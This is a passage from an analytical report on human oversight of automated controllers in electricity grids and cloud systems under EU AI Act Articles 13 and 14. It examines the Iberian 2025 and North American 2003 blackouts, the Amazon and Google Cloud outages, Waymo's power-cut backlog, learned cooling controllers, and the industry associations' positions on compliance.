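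The two accounts also disagree about whether the measures against the oscillations worked. Red Eléctrica says they were effective every time, and the panel agrees that they damped the oscillations. EPRI estimates that the damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die away, was 1 per cent or less during the oscillations, while good practice is to keep it above 5 per cent. The operators' measures may not have ended the oscillations, since by Red Eléctrica's own account the first one ended when the solar plant stabilised itself. An operator who sees a problem disappear after taking an action can easily credit the action, and may be more inclined to repeat it if the problem returns, as the oscillations did sixteen minutes later.

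The pace of work made it harder for operators to learn from the results of their actions. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting the voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed a voltage setting on a direct-current link. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. Software that checks whether the grid could survive the next fault typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so its latest result could already be out of date. EPRI does not know which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

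EPRI listened to recordings of the operators' calls with the distribution company in the south-west and says the operators knew they were short of voltage control. On the calls, they said that the south had too few suitable generators and that the market's price order was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether the operators thought they were allowed to ignore that order. If they thought they were not, knowing about the shortage did little to help them. Article 26 addresses this problem by requiring overseers to have both competence and authority.

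A better display might also have helped. According to pv magazine, the final report found that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power that generators should have absorbed and what they did absorb. Several large conventional generators met their target less than 75 per cent of the time and faced no financial penalty. An operator who had seen that gap at 11:00 would have known that part of the grid's reserve was not available. This finding most closely matches Article 14(4), which requires that overseers be able to monitor a system and detect unexpected performance.

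The match is imperfect because other companies owned the equipment. Even if the solar plant's control system had been a high-risk AI system, with instructions that described the oscillation and how to stop it, the plant's owner would have received those instructions under Article 13, but Red Eléctrica's control room would not.

All these accounts were written with hindsight, by groups with different stakes. Red Eléctrica stresses the power plants' failures, while EPRI, whose sponsors own power plants, pays more attention to the grid company's decisions. The panel found no single cause and expressly left it to others to determine liability. Its finding about manual reactors is the most secure, because it rests on recorded switching times and the parties that could be blamed instead of Red Eléctrica agree with it.

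### An alarm system that stopped without warning

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 developed slowly enough that people could have prevented it. A joint US-Canadian task force published its final report in April 2004. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company whose operators relied on software to raise an alarm when a line disconnected or a voltage went outside its limits. At 14:14 the alarm software stalled. The screens still worked, and nothing on them indicated that the alarms had stopped, so the grid appeared normal to the operators.

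The task force reconstructed what followed:

- at 15:05, a major transmission line touched a tree and disconnected;
- at 15:32 and 15:41, two more lines disconnected, each having taken on extra load from those already lost;
- at about 15:42, the operators recognised that their alarm system was not working;
- just before 16:06, the loss of another line began a cascade that nobody could stop;
- by 16:13, about 50 million people had no power.

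The operators therefore worked for almost an hour and a half without knowing that their alarms had failed. The company's computer staff received an automatic page at 14:41, when the server running the alarm software failed. They restarted it by 15:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. Neighbouring grid companies telephoned about lines that seemed to be in trouble, but the operators had no matching alarms and found the reports hard to believe.

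The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should also have noticed, but its software for estimating the state of the whole network gave no reliable results for most of the afternoon. An analyst had turned off the software's automatic trigger to correct a data error and forgotten to turn it back on. Later, missing information about another line kept the software from working properly until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

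The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last line failed could have prevented the blackout. Even a well-informed operator would find that decision hard, because it means cutting off many customers to prevent something that may not happen. The FirstEnergy operators had about 24 minutes to make it once they knew about the alarms, and they first had to work out which lines they had lost.

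Of the items in Articles 13 and 14, the duty to provide suitable interface tools would have mattered most. The provider of the voltage controller could meet it with a signal such as a clock on the alarm screen that turns red if the alarm software has not completed a check in the last minute. Without such a signal, an operator who sees no alarms cannot tell whether there are no faults or the alarm software has failed. Most oversight checklists also omit this, so an auditor could have correctly confirmed on 13 August that the control room had an alarm system without checking whether operators would know if it failed. The instructions for use could add what to do when the alarms fail, such as telephoning substations and checking lines by hand.

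The case provides less evidence about the operators' ability to understand a complicated controller. The information FirstEnergy's operators needed was not hard to interpret. Lines had disconnected, and the company's equipment had recorded it. With working alarms, the operators might still have reacted too slowly, but they could have started responding about 37 minutes earlier, when the first major line disconnected.

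### Amazon's missing addresses

Engineers later traced FirstEnergy's alarm failure to a race condition, a software error that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. A race condition also disrupted Amazon Web Services, the world's largest cloud provider, on 20 October 2025, and Amazon described the error in a public post-event summary.

Programs on the internet find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into numerical addresses. Amazon's database service DynamoDB has so many servers that software keeps its DNS record up to date. One component, the planner, regularly makes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another component, the enactor, independently apply the latest list, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

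That night one enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through an old list, a second enactor put a much newer one into effect and started deleting obsolete lists. The slow enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, because it had checked whether its list was current only once, at the start. The second enactor deleted that old list as obsolete, which removed every address from the record for Amazon's Northern Virginia region. This also left the record in an inconsistent state that no enactor could repair, so people had to repair it.

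The failure began at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified the DNS record as the source 50 minutes later, at 00:38. They had some internal tools working again by 01:15 and had restored the addresses by 02:25. Customers' connections recovered over the next 15 minutes. Amazon then switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could correct the error.

Diagnosis alone took Amazon's engineers 50 minutes, even though their company had built the system and they had its code and logs. The operator on the regional grid has nine minutes to get from detection to a safe handover. Amazon's engineers also had the advantage that DNS has a good safe state. Addresses seldom all change at once, so a record frozen at its last correct version would have kept most customers connected for some time. A limit that blocked the publication of an empty record would have prevented the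 outage without involving a person.

The repair caused further problems, including one in which engineers successfully stopped an automated process. Amazon's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, test each server and remove those that fail. From about 05:30 they were testing new servers whose network connections were not yet complete, so they kept removing capacity and putting it back. Amazon's monitoring detected this at 06:52. At 09:36 engineers disabled the automatic removal, and the available servers returned to use. They turned it on again at 14:09, when the underlying problem was over. Disabling the removal is close to what Article 14(4) means by interrupting a system and bringing it to a halt in a safe state. It still took more than two and a half hours from detection, because someone had to establish that a safety mechanism was causing the damage.

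The code that caused the Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 came with a control to disable it, which Google calls a "red button". The outage began when a new policy with blank fields reached a program that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are authorised. The program could not handle the blanks and crashed in every region within seconds. According to Google's incident report, engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The button was ready to use about 25 minutes after the outage began, and engineers had applied it everywhere by the 40-minute mark.

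So understanding the fault took 10 of those 40 minutes, and acting on it took the other 30. An auditor would have found a stop button and perhaps marked the requirement as met, but the button would have been too slow for a grid with nine minutes to act. Stopping the faulty code also did not restore everything. In Google's largest affected region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded a database they all needed, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

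Articles 13 and 14 would not clearly apply to either outage, because the programs followed rules that engineers had written and the Commission's draft guidelines exclude most network optimisation. If the articles did apply, the most useful provisions would have been the stop procedure and, for Amazon, the requirement that the instructions describe foreseeable circumstances that create risk. Components often run slowly in large computer systems, so a provider could reasonably ask before an outage what happens when one enactor falls far behind the others.

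### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had several hundred cars in the area. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm what it has detected before it continues.

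Waymo said three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 traffic signals that had lost power that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that they created a backlog. Some waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening, told its cars to pull over or return to their depots, and resumed the next day. It said that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would change the software to account for a widespread power cut.

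Waymo's explanation did not include the length of the queue or the time at which staff recognised the problem, so nobody can work out from it how quickly they reacted. Such a queue can grow quickly. If, for example, 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, and a power cut raises the number of requests from 5 to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars or repeat requests are waiting, and a new request will wait 15 minutes. Before the power cut, the same workers would have been idle most of the time, and a manager could have concluded that there were too many of them.

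In this case, unlike the others, the human check was the bottleneck. Each request was sensible on its own, but one event caused them all. The same would happen if a storm led fifty grid controllers to request approval from one operator within a minute. Pausing for an answer is also safe only if the system can wait. For example, a car that stops at a junction protects its passengers but may block a fire engine.

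In the EU, vehicle-approval law would govern such a car, and Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to it directly. For an infrastructure controller, the relevant provision is Article 14(3), which requires oversight to match the context of use. It would be useful for the instructions to state how many requests the controller makes per hour on a normal day and on the worst foreseeable day, how many people are needed to answer them, and what the controller does if nobody answers.

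### The cases compared

The table gives the time at which staff understood enough to act, where investigators or companies have published it.

| Failure | When staff understood the problem | Could they stop it? | Provision most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Knew of weak voltage control in the south before the collapse; found the source of the first oscillation only afterwards | Perhaps, with action hours earlier; not after 12:32 | Monitoring for unexpected performance, Article 14(4) |
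| United States and Canada, 2003 | About 88 minutes after the alarms failed | Yes, by cutting off customers, until just before 16:06 | Suitable interface tools, Article 14(1) |
| Amazon, 2025 | 50 minutes after the addresses disappeared | Only after the harm had begun; repair took over two and a half hours | Stop procedure, Article 14(4); foreseeable risks, Article 13(3) |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Within 10 minutes | Yes, after 40 minutes in most regions | Stop procedure, Article 14(4) |
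| San Francisco, 2025 | Not published | Yes, by suspending the service | Measures suited to the context of use, Article 14(3); their description, Article 13(3) |

Stopping the automation was seldom the hardest part. Google was the only case in which the stop command took longer than the diagnosis. The operators in Ohio had no faulty controller to stop and needed to know the state of their own network. In Spain, better information in the morning would probably have helped more than any stop button at 12:32. This pattern fits the out-of-the-loop problem from the experiments on supervision.

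A learned controller could make diagnosis harder than it was in these cases. Amazon's engineers could read the enactors' code and find the step at which a check had gone out of date, but the numbers θ in the voltage controller contain no such step. However, an operator can switch to a fallback controller before finding the error. Amazon's engineers disabled the automatic removal of servers long before anyone had corrected its design. If a safe fallback exists, stopping a controller therefore takes no longer than fully explaining its failure.

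The cases are also a biased sample, since investigators study failures. If operators catch 95 of 100 dangerous faults, a collection of blackout reports will contain the five they missed, and a reader might conclude that human oversight never works. Reports filed under the AI Act's serious-incident rules would have the same bias. Even Amazon's account of how its engineers disabled the faulty server checks is public only as part of its report on a much larger outage.

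## Learned controllers in service and the companies that run them

Companies that run learned controllers mostly publish their successes, unlike blackout investigators, who publish failures. Two of the more detailed company accounts concern cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the software that has run the cooling in several Google data centres since 2018. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial of a similar controller in commercial buildings. *Powering Europe's future* (2025), a paper from the European technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, gives a much shorter account of AI that adjusts heating and ventilation in Stockholm schools.

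| Question | Google data centres | Two commercial sites | Stockholm schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it be high-risk? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Does it act or recommend? | Acts | Acts, through the building's control system | Not stated |
| What do staff know about its limits? | Operators define them | Facility managers helped to define them | Not stated |
| How can people stop it? | By leaving AI mode at any time | By switching the building's control system back | Not stated |
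| What takes over? | The site's earlier rules | The site's rule-based controller | Not stated |
| Has anyone used this? | Not stated | Yes, on a schedule | Not stated |

Google's controller would probably not be classed as high-risk because it optimises cooling and its failure would seldom hurt anyone directly. The other two serve individual sites rather than supplying the public with heating or electricity. Google and its partners were therefore under no legal duty like Article 14's when they added a way to stop these controllers.

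### Google's cooling controller

Google began in 2016 with a system that only recommended settings, which operators checked and applied themselves. Their approval was meant to be the safeguard, but according to Gamble and Gao, the operators said this work took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the same savings without it. The present controller acts every five minutes without approval.

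At each step, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. The software discards combinations that have low-confidence predictions or would break limits set by the operators, then sends the best of the rest to the data centre. There, a local control system checks the settings against its own limits before applying them. If the controller still breaks a safety limit, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, making the change gradually to avoid a jolt. An operator can also leave AI mode at any time, which returns control to the rules that ran the plant before.

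This design provides very well for two of the abilities in Article 14(4), overriding and stopping. It is harder to judge how well operators can monitor the controller or interpret its output, because Gamble and Gao don't describe the screen or explain how an operator would recognise a bad setting. The confidence check might not help with a drifting sensor, because a reading that is slightly too low can look normal and the networks may be confident despite the error. The second check, at the data centre, would catch the error only if it used a different sensor.

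One of Google's operators was amazed that the controller had learned to save energy by using winter weather to make the cooling water colder than normal. But when the water first turns colder, an operator may be unable to tell whether the controller is saving energy or the system has a fault.

Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when the autonomous controller started and around 30 per cent better nine months later. Google had kept the controller within narrow limits, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured, though good results within narrow limits are only modest evidence of how the controller would perform within wider ones.

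People who worked on the project wrote the account during the controller's first months. It doesn't report whether an operator ever left AI mode because of a fault, or how long the change took. Perhaps nothing went wrong, or operators may have caught problems that Google had no reason to publish.

Outsiders still disagree about whether Google's data-centre cooling controller uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. Data Centre Magazine (2026) credits reinforcement learning with a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, a figure that came from Google. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the controller as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that establishes it. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm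 similar to the one in the data centres. This is decent evidence that the controller uses reinforcement learning, though "similar" leaves some doubt. The answer would matter to an operator because some reinforcement-learning systems experiment on the plant they control. The controller's status under the Act would be the same either way, because it infers its settings from data.

### A trial in two commercial sites

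Luo and colleagues tested such a system with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, at two sites, a chiller plant that cooled several university buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose values for 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. It had to use as little energy as possible while staying within 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting measurements.

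Luo and colleagues call the controller's output "recommendations", but no person had to approve them. They went to the building's control system, which could adjust them for safety before passing them to the equipment. Because the word "recommendations" suggests that a person decides, a grid company buying a controller should ask who or what receives them.

The controller tested up to 100,000 candidate combinations of settings at each step. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the measurements that had limits. The networks shared a design but had started training from different random values, so their disagreement gave a rough measure of uncertainty. The controller kept a candidate only if

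μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction for a measurement, σ is the disagreement between the networks, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose water must stay at or below 8 °C, the average prediction is 7.6 °C, the disagreement is 0.3 and α is 2. The cautious estimate is then 8.2 °C, and the controller rejects the candidate even though the average prediction is within the limit. If no candidate is safe, the controller returns the plant to its rule-based controller, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains.

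Among the remaining candidates, the controller usually chose the setting with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between predictions. Occasionally it explored, and then it favoured settings with more disagreement because their effects were uncertain. This is a sensible way to learn about a chiller plant, but a supervisor can mistake an experiment for a malfunction unless the screen labels it. A provider of a voltage controller would do well to state in the instructions whether the controller ever explores on a live grid, and to let operators turn exploration off.

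The trial also revealed a problem with accuracy figures. The older data came from a rule-based controller that had hardly varied many of its settings, so networks trained on these data could score well by predicting energy use from the other measurements alone. Many did so, which made them nearly useless for choosing between settings. Luo and colleagues found this only by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, but a provider could truthfully report an excellent figure for a model with this defect.

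Setting the limits was also difficult. Facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance, especially in mathematical form. Some limits could not all be satisfied at once, so the engineers and managers had to work out which ones the plant needed. The managers' ability to recognise bad states they had not written down is one of the better practical arguments for human oversight, because a person watching the plant can catch problems that the automatic checks miss. This assumes that the person is paying attention and has the right measurements on the screen.

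The controller chose the settings, so it could always keep them within their limits. It relied on predictions to keep measurements within limits, so it could not guarantee that they would stay there. Luo and colleagues report that it met the measurement limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based controller. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that the engineers had made too tight.

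The trial is unusually relevant to the regional grid because its sensors drifted. The chillers' temperature readings gradually moved away from those in the shared pipe, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. The controller learned to correct for some of this error. On the grid, a similar correction might prevent the problem altogether. It could also hide a failing sensor until the error became too large to correct, a risk Bainbridge warned about. After someone repaired the sensor, the controller could be wrong for a while because it would still be correcting for the old error.

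### Stopping on schedule

To compare the two controllers fairly, Luo and colleagues alternated them daily for about three months at each site. If they switched every day, control changed up to about 90 times per site, about half of them from the learned controller back to the rules, though they paused one of the tests in August. Such repeated switching is better evidence that the fallback works than an untested stop button. A grid company could do something similar by running its ordinary transformer controllers one day a month, which would show that the fallback still works and give operators some practice with it.

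But the daily changes were planned, and engineers could prepare for them. The automatic return to the rules happens when the learned controller can find no safe setting, so the rules may take over when the plant is in its worst state. Luo and colleagues also excluded the first two hours after every change from their comparison, so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results. The operator of the regional grid has nine minutes, far less than the two hours a building can wait to settle.

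The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based controls at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. Trane had tuned the rule-based controls beforehand, so these savings are probably conservative. The savings were smaller in hot weather and when demand for cooling was high, because the machines were already running near their maximum and there was less to optimise. The trial ran in milder seasons, so it tested the controller less in the conditions where a cooling failure would matter most.

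Two features of the trial would make compliance with the Act harder for a similar controller on a grid. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plant, and without one a provider cannot safely inject dangerous faults to see whether operators notice them. They also retrained the networks every day. A provider could not repeat a trial with people for each daily version, so it would have to either keep the same version for several months, which would somewhat reduce performance, or rely on automatic tests of each update.

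The researchers had the controller plan over a fixed period, partly because facility managers understand that more easily than the usual method of giving later results gradually less weight. Article 13 should encourage design choices like this, which are hard to make after the controller is finished.

### Schools in Stockholm and software on the grid

The Stockholm case shows how little information a success story may contain. According to DIGITALEUROPE, its member Schneider Electric installed AI that optimises heating, ventilation and air conditioning in 87 public schools between 2020 and 2024. DIGITALEUROPE's paper reports annual savings of 597 megawatt-hours (MWh) of heat, 881.75 MWh of electricity, 250.65 tonnes of carbon dioxide and €1.3 million.

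These figures are hard to reconcile. The carbon savings for heat and electricity add up to about 259 tonnes, not 251. Dividing €1.3 million by the 1,479 MWh saved gives about €880 per MWh, several times what a school would normally pay for energy. The €1.3 million may include maintenance or other savings that the paper leaves out. DIGITALEUROPE doesn't say who can stop the system, what happens when they do, or whether a classroom ever became too cold.

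More is known about whether electricity grid companies use AI than about what they allow it to control. *How AI Is Shaping EU Electricity Grids* (Curro, Andreadou and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses data collected from the companies that run Europe's local distribution grids to give a first overview of how they are implementing the AI Act. ATA Insights' *How the EU AI Act is quietly reshaping electricity grids*, an announcement for a webinar with three of the researchers, gives two of the results: over 60 per cent of the companies already use AI in core grid operations, and nearly 90 per cent know about the Act.

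"Core grid operations" could cover anything from a demand forecast to a controller that adjusts transformers, and only the second resembles the case of the regional grid. Forecasting seems much more common. The energy trade publisher Enlit reports on an assessment in which only two uses of AI in smart grids, forecasting demand and forecasting renewable generation, had reached the highest level of technical readiness. On that evidence, most European operators who use AI today can still disregard its output.

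Suppliers offer software that can act on its own. In DIGITALEUROPE's paper, for example, the chip company Qualcomm describes devices in substations and transformers that can correct minor anomalies before they grow. Qualcomm names no grid company that uses them and gives no failure rate. Operators would need at least a record of what the devices had corrected.

### What the companies ask for

Eurelectric (2025), which represents Europe's electricity industry, responded in July 2025 to the Commission's consultation on high-risk systems. It wanted the category limited to AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, leaving out "supportive or peripheral algorithms". It argued that a broad definition would add compliance work without improving safety. It also warned that documentation and logging duties could ruin the business case for some systems, delay the development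 of others, and force companies to shut down useful algorithms because they lacked the resources to comply.

It raised some reasonable questions about unclear law, such as what counts as a substantial modification and whether a company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer. But one of the burdens it mentioned was assessing effects on fundamental rights, and Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure from that assessment.

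DIGITALEUROPE likewise cautions against a broad reading of "safety component" for electricity grids, because it expects this would delay AI that the grids need. The German energy and water association BDEW fears that a disproportionate number of the industry's applications could count as high-risk, and wants the German regulator to clarify the law. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, would generally treat human oversight as a reason to keep a system out of the high-risk category. Like the Commission's electricity examples, this would let a company avoid the human-oversight requirements of Article 14 on the grounds that a person oversees the system.

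DIGITALEUROPE also calls concerns about losing human control "unfounded", arguing that properly designed AI leaves the final authority with human experts. This conclusion holds only for AI that is designed that way. Google's operators can leave AI mode because engineers built a way to do so and kept the old rules ready. Article 14 is meant to prevent AI controllers without these features from being used on the grid.

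In November 2025, ENTSO-E, whose members run the transmission grids, asked for AI safety standards designed for critical infrastructure, clear liability rules for AI tools in control rooms, and mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports operators without displacing their oversight. It also asked for simulators for training and validation, and for certification to close gaps in compliance. Certification would go further than the Act, which lets providers of infrastructure systems assess themselves.

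These positions can be reconciled, since a company can want few systems classed as high-risk and strict, specific rules for those few. The difference may also reflect the members' work. A transmission company that loses control of its grid can black out a country, while many of Eurelectric's members are smaller or have other businesses. Both associations were giving opinions rather than measurements, and both had an interest in the outcome. ENTSO-E's members, for instance, would gain from liability rules that made suppliers pay for a controller's mistakes.

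Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* points out that the Act sets duties to meet before an accident but no rules on compensation afterwards. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability. The revised Product Liability Directive now covers software, but a company whose network is damaged by a failing AI system may have to rely on national law, which differs between countries. Eurelectric considers the definition of a safety component too broad, but the School reports that stakeholders and researchers have often called it too narrow, because it could leave out promising uses such as software that shifts customers' demand.

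### What compliance would add

Eurelectric's warning about shutting down algorithms is a prediction, made about a year before the duties were then due to apply. Heymann, Parginos and colleagues (2023) had already examined compliance costs and profitability in *Operating AI systems in the electricity sector under European's AI Act*, but they worked from the proposal, before legislators had agreed on the final text. Companies may also be preparing for the wrong penalties. ATA Insights advertised its webinar by citing fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of turnover, twice the limit that applies to breaches of Articles 13 and 14.

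The usual reply to the cost argument is that the duties only formalise good practice, since a careful company already tests a controller, records its commands, writes down its limits and keeps a way to switch it off. Engineers on both cooling projects did much of this without any legal duty, which supports that reply. The Florence School of Regulation also says, in a piece based on research funded by the Commission's energy department, that the high-risk obligations generally help create a safe and trustworthy environment.

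If the reply is right, a good company already spends most of what compliance costs, and the law adds only the rest. In a hypothetical case, an algorithm earns a grid company €500,000 over five years after all its present costs, and full compliance would cost €600,000. If the company does none of the required work today, it will switch the algorithm off. If it already does two-thirds of the work, the law adds only €200,000, and the algorithm is still worth running. A supplier with ten customers could spread much of the €600,000 among them, but a grid company that built its own algorithm would have to pay it all.

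Both sides can be right about different companies. The paper on the trial in commercial buildings has 36 authors from DeepMind, Google and Trane. A regional grid company with two data scientists does not have that kind of help, and Eurelectric's *Strategic Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector* (2025) mentions a shortage of specialised digital skills. Good practice at Google is therefore weak evidence that compliance would be cheap for everyone.

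The warning is most convincing for small tools that companies build themselves. But many of these only forecast or advise, and the draft guidelines and the 2026 amendment leave most such tools outside the high-risk category. The algorithms that companies might still have to switch off are mainly those whose failure could endanger people. If a company has never tested such an algorithm with a faulty sensor and cannot afford to, switching it off may be right, even if it was useful in normal operation.

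Grid companies could meet the same standard at lower cost. Shared simulators, which ENTSO-E wants, would spare each company from building its own. The Commission proposed in July 2026 that grid companies set up a voluntary framework for sharing data, partly so that developers can test new technology for running grids. Eurelectric says in its response that rules on network charges sometimes discourage digital tools because they treat the tools as running costs and don't let distribution companies recover everything they spend. Testing and documentation would largely be running costs too. National regulators could let grid companies recover these costs through network charges. Customers would then pay for the oversight, and companies would have less reason to switch off a controller that passes its tests.
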